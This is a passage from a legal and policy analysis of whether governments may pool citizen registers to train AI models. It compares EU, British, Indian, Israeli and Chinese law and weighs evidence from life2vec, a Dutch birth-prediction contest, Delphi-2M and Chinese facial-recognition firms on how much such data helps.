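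Both rulings depend on the state acting through a company. The judges added that the EU's privacy rules for communications do not apply when a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on companies. When a ministry gives its registers to a security service, no company is involved either, so it is open to argument whether the GDPR covers the ministry's side of the transfer. The court does not appear to have decided this.

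There are good reasons to think the GDPR applies when a civilian ministry transfers records to a security service. The ministry is not itself a security body, and the GDPR's clause on restricting people's rights for national security would have little point if every transfer for that purpose fell outside the regulation. In a 2021 case about Latvian drivers' penalty points, the EU's Court of Justice also held that an activity is not exempt from the GDPR merely because it is an activity of the state. A government would reply that a transfer at the security service's request is itself a national security activity.

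The European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion, and it binds Britain as well as every EU member. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle but required independent authorisation at the outset, supervision while it continues and independent review afterwards. Britain's earlier regime failed, partly because ministers, rather than an independent body, had approved the warrants. The court also reasoned that the interference with privacy grows as an agency moves from automated collection to analysts reading the material. An agency could cite this to argue that training an AI model is a mild interference, though critics could answer that the court wanted safeguards at every stage.

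### India's exemption by notice

Section 17 of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 lets the central government exempt any state body it names from the whole Act. The permitted grounds include state security, public order and friendly relations with other countries. The government needs only to publish a notification, without approval from a judge or regulator, and the section does not require the exemption to be necessary or proportionate. A 2018 draft law by a government-appointed committee would have required both, as well as an act of Parliament. The minister responsible for the 2023 Act defended its exemptions as fewer than the GDPR's, but European security services exempt from the GDPR must still satisfy the European Court of Human Rights.

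The power takes effect in May 2027 together with the Act's main duties, so security bodies have little need for an exemption before then. After that, the constitutional right to privacy would be the main limit on its use. In 2021, in a case about spyware on the phones of journalists and politicians, India's Supreme Court refused to give the government a "free pass" whenever it invokes national security, and appointed experts to investigate. The following year the experts reported that the government had not cooperated.

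### The model that Unit 8200 trained

In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, had built a large language model from intercepted Palestinian communications, including phone calls and text messages from the occupied territories. According to the report, the unit wanted a tool like ChatGPT that could understand spoken Arabic and answer questions about people under surveillance. In 2024 a former military intelligence technologist told a conference that the team had tried to gather all the Arabic data the state had ever had.

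The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not find out whether it had since been put into use. Their account relies on that public talk and on former officials, so the details are less certain than those of Foresight, the English model trained on patient records. The military declined to answer questions about the model.

A technical reason for using such data is that public Arabic text is mostly formal and differs greatly from the dialects people speak on the phone. A model that understood the dialects could reduce translation mistakes. But a source told the reporters that AI also helped track human rights activists and monitor Palestinian construction, which goes well beyond preventing attacks.

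Israel's privacy statute does little to restrain the use of Palestinians' calls to train AI, because it frees named security bodies, including military intelligence, from liability for infringements they reasonably commit in their work. Israel is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and Palestinians in the West Bank live largely under military orders. They can petition Israel's Supreme Court, but people whose calls went into a secret training set would have had no way of knowing before the press reported it.

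### When a ministry hands over its registers

Suppose the invented country's ministries give their tax, benefit and health registers to its domestic security service, which trains a model on all three. In the United States, the main obstacle to this would be the ban on disclosing records to another agency, which the security exemptions do not lift.

**Britain** puts few limits on giving records to the intelligence services but strict limits on the services themselves. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give them information for their work, even if doing so would otherwise breach a duty of confidence. Data protection law still applies, so the ministries would need a legal basis, but a national security exemption could release them from purpose limitation. MI5 would then need a specific warrant under Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and would have to persuade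 a minister and a judge that it needed everyone's incomes and diagnoses. That would be difficult if the records were for training a general model, and less difficult for a narrow model during an emergency.

MI5 would still need a warrant if it left the registers with the ministries and connected to them there. The UK government's *Intelligence services’ use of third party bulk personal datasets* (2025) explains that Part 7B, also added in 2024, requires a double-locked warrant when an agency examines data that a government department holds. But Part 7B does not apply if the department's own employee examines the data and reports back. Ministry staff could perhaps train the model and give MI5 only the weights. Neither regime would clearly cover this unless the weights retained enough personal data to count as a bulk dataset.

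**EU member states** would mostly apply their own law, and some of their courts review it strictly. A French provision let public authorities pass the intelligence services any information useful to the services' work. In July 2021 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether statutes are constitutional, struck it down because parliament had set no safeguards and had not specified the kinds of information, which could include health data. Parliament passed a more detailed replacement within weeks. A transfer of three whole registers would therefore need a statute that described it, and in Germany the 1983 census judgment would count against a statute with an open-ended purpose.

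**India** has few statutory obstacles to pooling records for AI training. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 lets state bodies process data for national security without consent, and a security service that the government had exempted could train on the registers without following any of the Act's rules. Tax secrecy is already weaker than it was, because in 2020 the tax authorities agreed to share account numbers and bank details with ten agencies through NATGRID, a network that connects government databases for intelligence and police work. Section 17 of the Act also exempts the central government's processing of data that an exempt body sends to it, so ministries could give the service separate registers and get back one combined dataset that the Act no longer protected. Opponents would have to base a legal challenge on the constitution.

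**Israel's** privacy law lets security bodies receive information from other public bodies for their work unless other legislation forbids it, so their access to each register would depend on its secrecy rules. Palestinians in the West Bank have less protection. The Civil Administration, which issues many of their work and travel permits, is part of the defence establishment, so a security service would not need to ask a civilian ministry for those files.

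## How much does a government's AI gain from citizen records?

A security service that obtained the invented country's tax, benefit and health registers would hold data that no technology company has. The data would improve a general-purpose model very little. A model that predicts events in people's lives does need such records, but recent tests suggest that it needs far fewer than governments tend to ask for.

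### How much text is in a health register?

Developers measure training data in tokens. Foresight's 10 billion medical events come to about 10 billion tokens if software stores each event as one code. A general-purpose model learns from sentences, so the project team would write each event as a sentence, such as "In March 2021 the patient went into hospital with pneumonia". At a generous 20 tokens per event, the total would be 200 billion tokens.

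Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. The written-out register would equal about 1.3% of that, and the coded version less than 0.1%. Newer datasets may well be larger, which would make these shares smaller.

Income and job records would add a similar amount. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) limited their model, life2vec, to 2,560 tokens per person, covering eight years of work and hospital records, and shortened longer histories to fit. At that limit, 60 million people would supply about 154 billion tokens, or another 1%.

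Doctors' letters and caseworkers' notes would probably add the most. If the invented country has 500 million of them, averaging 1,000 tokens each, they come to 500 billion tokens. Adding the other records brings the total to about 850 billion tokens, just under 6% of Llama 3.1's training data.

A government would gain more from citizen records if few people write its national language online, because official letters could be a large part of the text available in that language. But a government that only wants a model to write the language well can start with laws, court judgments, parliamentary debates and library archives, which raise far fewer privacy problems than medical files.

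### What makes general-purpose models better

Better algorithms have improved AI models more than extra text has. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives figures on how the company's models have improved. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating artificial data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score.

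Extra text would mainly lower a model's pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, improved considerably without getting better at predicting text. According to Anthropic's figures, all three had a loss of 0.279, but their scores on the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

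*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability to about a sixth each year. Even if 6% more text were worth as much as 6% more computing power, which is a generous assumption, developers would get the same benefit from better algorithms in under two weeks.

Better data accounts for part of what people call algorithmic progress, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "a bit of a misnomer". But a register of diagnoses and payslips is a poor source of such data because it repeats a few thousand codes millions of times and contains almost no reasoning, programming or explanation.

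Administrative records could be more useful in reinforcement learning. If a benefits agency wanted an AI agent to process claims, it could turn old claims with known outcomes into practice tasks and score the agent on each one. A few thousand well-checked cases might be enough. Privacy law would rarely prevent this, since the agency would be using its own files for work it already does.

### What life2vec learned from Danish registers

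The reverse is true for population models, because the records are all of the training data and training takes little computing power. We estimated earlier that one pass over the invented country's health events would take two or three days on a single chip.

life2vec was trained inside Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, on two registers covering 2008 to 2015. One lists the taxable payments each resident receives, with details such as job, industry, municipality and working hours. The other lists hospital visits and diagnoses. The dataset covered 3,252,086 people, all aged 25 to 65 with at least 12 income records in 2015. It therefore left out children, most pensioners and people with irregular incomes, groups that include many of the people a welfare ministry deals with.

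The software turned each record into a short "sentence" in an artificial language. A hospital visit became two or three tokens and a payment became three to seven, with incomes sorted into 100 levels. The model first learned to fill in hidden tokens and to recognise whether events were in the right order. The researchers then trained it further on the outcome they wanted to predict.

*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the life2vec model could predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. On a measure where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, life2vec scored 0.41. That was 11% better than the alternatives, which included life tables, logistic regression (a standard statistical method) and simpler neural networks.

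Life2vec did less well on personality. The researchers tried to predict how 9,794 people had answered four questionnaire items about extraversion. According to the preprint, life2vec beat a simpler neural network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

It also missed deaths that had no warning signs in the registers. The researchers looked at five people who died even though the model had placed them among those most likely to survive. Two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack.

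Danish rules limited how anyone could use the model. The project used the research provisions of the GDPR, and Savcisens and colleagues explain that nobody may use such a model for automated decisions about individuals, for profiling, or to retrieve personal details it may have memorised. They describe life2vec as a research prototype that needs an audit before it informs policy.

### Why more records did not predict births

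Savcisens and colleagues concluded that accurate predictions about individuals are possible if the data is detailed enough. A later contest tested that idea on births. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). Savcisens is one of the paper's many authors.

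All the teams first used a survey of 1,382 people. Selected teams then used the national registers, which cover the whole target population of about six million. The organisers held back some households for the test. They scored each model by its F1, which combines precision (the share of the people it picked who did have a child) with recall (the share of new parents it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

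The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59. Among a million people, 150,000 of whom had a child, it would find 96,000 of them and wrongly pick nearly 80,000 others. The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76.

The two scores are not directly comparable, because 22% of the survey sample had a child but only 15% of the register sample did. After the researchers adjusted for this, the survey model scored between 0.63 and 0.68. When they ran both models on the same people, the register model again did no better. A large part of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they wanted children. A simple model based on that subject alone scored 0.64, higher than any score the teams got from the registers.

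A version of life2vec retrained for the contest scored 0.57, as did a fine-tuned language model. An older method that combines many decision trees won both parts of the contest. Sivak and colleagues estimated that chance in conception and pregnancy limits any model using the registers to an F1 of 0.88 to 0.96. The models using the registers fell well short of that limit, and combining the best ones did not close the gap.

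The most important result for the law is that training the best register model on more than about 100,000 people, or one in 600 residents of the invented country, hardly improved its accuracy. If this holds for other common events, a ministry that asked for everyone's records would struggle to show that it needed them, as European courts would require.

The result may not hold for every event. Births depend heavily on intentions, which registers do not record, whereas a person's next hospital admission may depend more on past admissions. A sample is also inadequate for rare diseases, which is why Foresight's researchers wanted everyone's records.

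*LifeSentence* (2026) also used fewer people, about 65,000, or one for every 50 in the life2vec dataset. It trained a language model on survey panels, which follow the same people for years, and the model outperformed traditional ones across 18 kinds of prediction task. Language models did less well in the birth contest, and the difference may come from the questions in the surveys.

### Predicting disease from volunteers

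*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes Delphi-2M, a model that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past illnesses. It is about as accurate as existing models built for a single disease. Delphi-2M uses a modified version of the GPT architecture, but has only about two million weights. Its developers trained it on data from 0.4 million participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study, who had agreed to take part in research.

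Researchers trained a model on volunteers outside Denmark, then tested it on 1.9 million Danes without changing its weights. A health ministry that could not lawfully train on its own patients' records could therefore consider a model trained on volunteers abroad, though it would still need a legal basis to run the model on its patients.

However, UK Biobank recruited volunteers aged 40 to 69, who were on average healthier and better off than the population. The researchers report that Delphi-2M learned biases from its training data. A ministry that used it to plan care for poor districts would be relying on data mostly from people better off than those it wanted to help.

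### What Chinese firms gained from police data

The strongest evidence that government data improves AI comes from facial recognition in China. Police forces there buy software from private companies, and some contracts give the company access to large amounts of surveillance video. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied whether this data helped the companies develop products for other customers.

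They collected information on facial recognition firms and their police contracts. They could not see how much video each firm received, so they measured each police agency's capacity to collect it and classed contracts as data-rich or data-scarce according to how well equipped the agency was. They then used a triple-differences design, which compares changes over time across several groups, to separate the effect of the data from the effect of winning government work.

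Firms with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial AI software than firms with data-scarce ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) attribute this to economies of scope, meaning that a firm can use the same data for several products at little extra cost. The firms also produced more software for government customers.

Well-equipped agencies may also set harder tasks, from which firms would learn even without keeping any data. The study's design reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. Beraja and colleagues do not treat the gains as a reason to pool everything. In their model, a surveillance state's demand for AI may raise growth but can also distort innovation, draw resources away from other work and infringe civil liberties.

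The finding applies best to products that recognise the same kind of thing the state has recorded. Faces filmed by street cameras are ideal training data for software that identifies faces on street cameras, just as South Korea's 170 million border photographs suited software for border checks. Tax returns do not match a chatbot's task in this way.

### What China's privacy law asks of state bodies

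The firms in the study won their contracts before China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. The law, which DigiChina translated into English as *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), resembles the GDPR in many ways and applies to state bodies. They do not need consent to handle data for their statutory duties, but they must stay within the powers that laws or administrative regulations give them and may not use more data than those duties require.

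Two articles would restrict the arrangement that Beraja and colleagues studied. Article 26 allows the use of images from cameras in public places only for public security, unless the people pictured separately consent to another use. Article 21 forbids contractors to use data for purposes outside their agreement, and requires them to return or delete it when the contract ends. A company that trained a commercial product on police video would appear to break both rules. It might reply that it had deleted the video and kept only a model, and neither article mentions models.

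The barrier is weaker in practice than this suggests, mainly because the government can authorise new uses itself. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, so officials who want to pool records for training need not go to the legislature. State bodies must notify the people whose records they use, unless the law requires secrecy or notice would impede their work.

Enforcement is weaker too. Mondaq's *China's GDPR is coming* explains that under the draft law, a state body in breach mainly faces an order from its superior body or the data protection authorities to correct the problem, and punishment of the officials responsible. The final law kept this arrangement. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute, so nobody could bring a case like the one that ended SyRI. China's example shows that similar wording restrains a state much less when every institution that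 can enforce it answers to the same leadership.

### Ways round a legal bar

No privacy law described so far stops a government from buying a general-purpose model or downloading an open one merely because its own registers are off limits. It can also adapt such a model to registers instead of training one from scratch. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) turned Swedish register entries into ordinary text and used them with existing models, including small language models, to predict who would move house. Adapting a model takes less work, but privacy law still applies because someone has to feed real people's records into it.

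Buying data, as the American agencies have done, could give a security service some of the information it wants, but it could not replace the tax or hospital registers.

Synthetic data looks more promising. Delphi-2M can generate artificial medical histories, and its researchers report that other models can learn from these without using real patient records. One lawful project could therefore supply training data for many others. But somebody must first train the generator on real records, and the artificial histories will reproduce the generator's biases. The generator may also reproduce any real person's history that it has memorised. Under the EDPB's test for models, a ministry could not assume that the output was anonymous.

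Consent works for research, as UK Biobank shows. The birth contest suggests that a few thousand volunteers' answers to good questions can be more useful than millions of register entries. Consent works badly for fraud detection, since few people who make false claims will volunteer. It also takes years to collect and leaves out people who distrust the state.

New legislation is the most complete way around the legal barriers, because it can authorise both pooling the records and training AI on them. It is slow, but reliable for a government that has a majority and can justify its purpose in court.

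### Which AI each bar slows

The rules affect different kinds of AI, and the loss to the government is not always large.

| Legal bar | AI it slows most | What the government loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on passing records between agencies | Population models that link income, benefits and health | Most of the links between registers, unless a statute allows them |
| Purpose limitation | Face and voice recognition trained on data from another service | Data that closely matches the task and is hard to replace |
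| Duty to use no more data than necessary | Models trained on everybody | Little accuracy for common events, much more for rare diseases |
| Research-only access | Scoring of named people | The use of the model on individuals, but not the training |
| Deletion deadlines | Fraud models that need long histories or the files of people cleared of suspicion | Older cases and examples of honest claims |

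The table omits general-purpose models because none of these rules slows their development much. A state that wanted to build one would be short of chips, researchers and training methods long before it ran short of text.

The gain from pooling records is hardest to predict for fraud models. An agency can usually train on its own claims even if sharing is banned, but the ban may remove the most useful evidence. For example, a claimant's file cannot show that an employer paid her a salary in the same month, but simply matching it with tax office records could, without any trained model.
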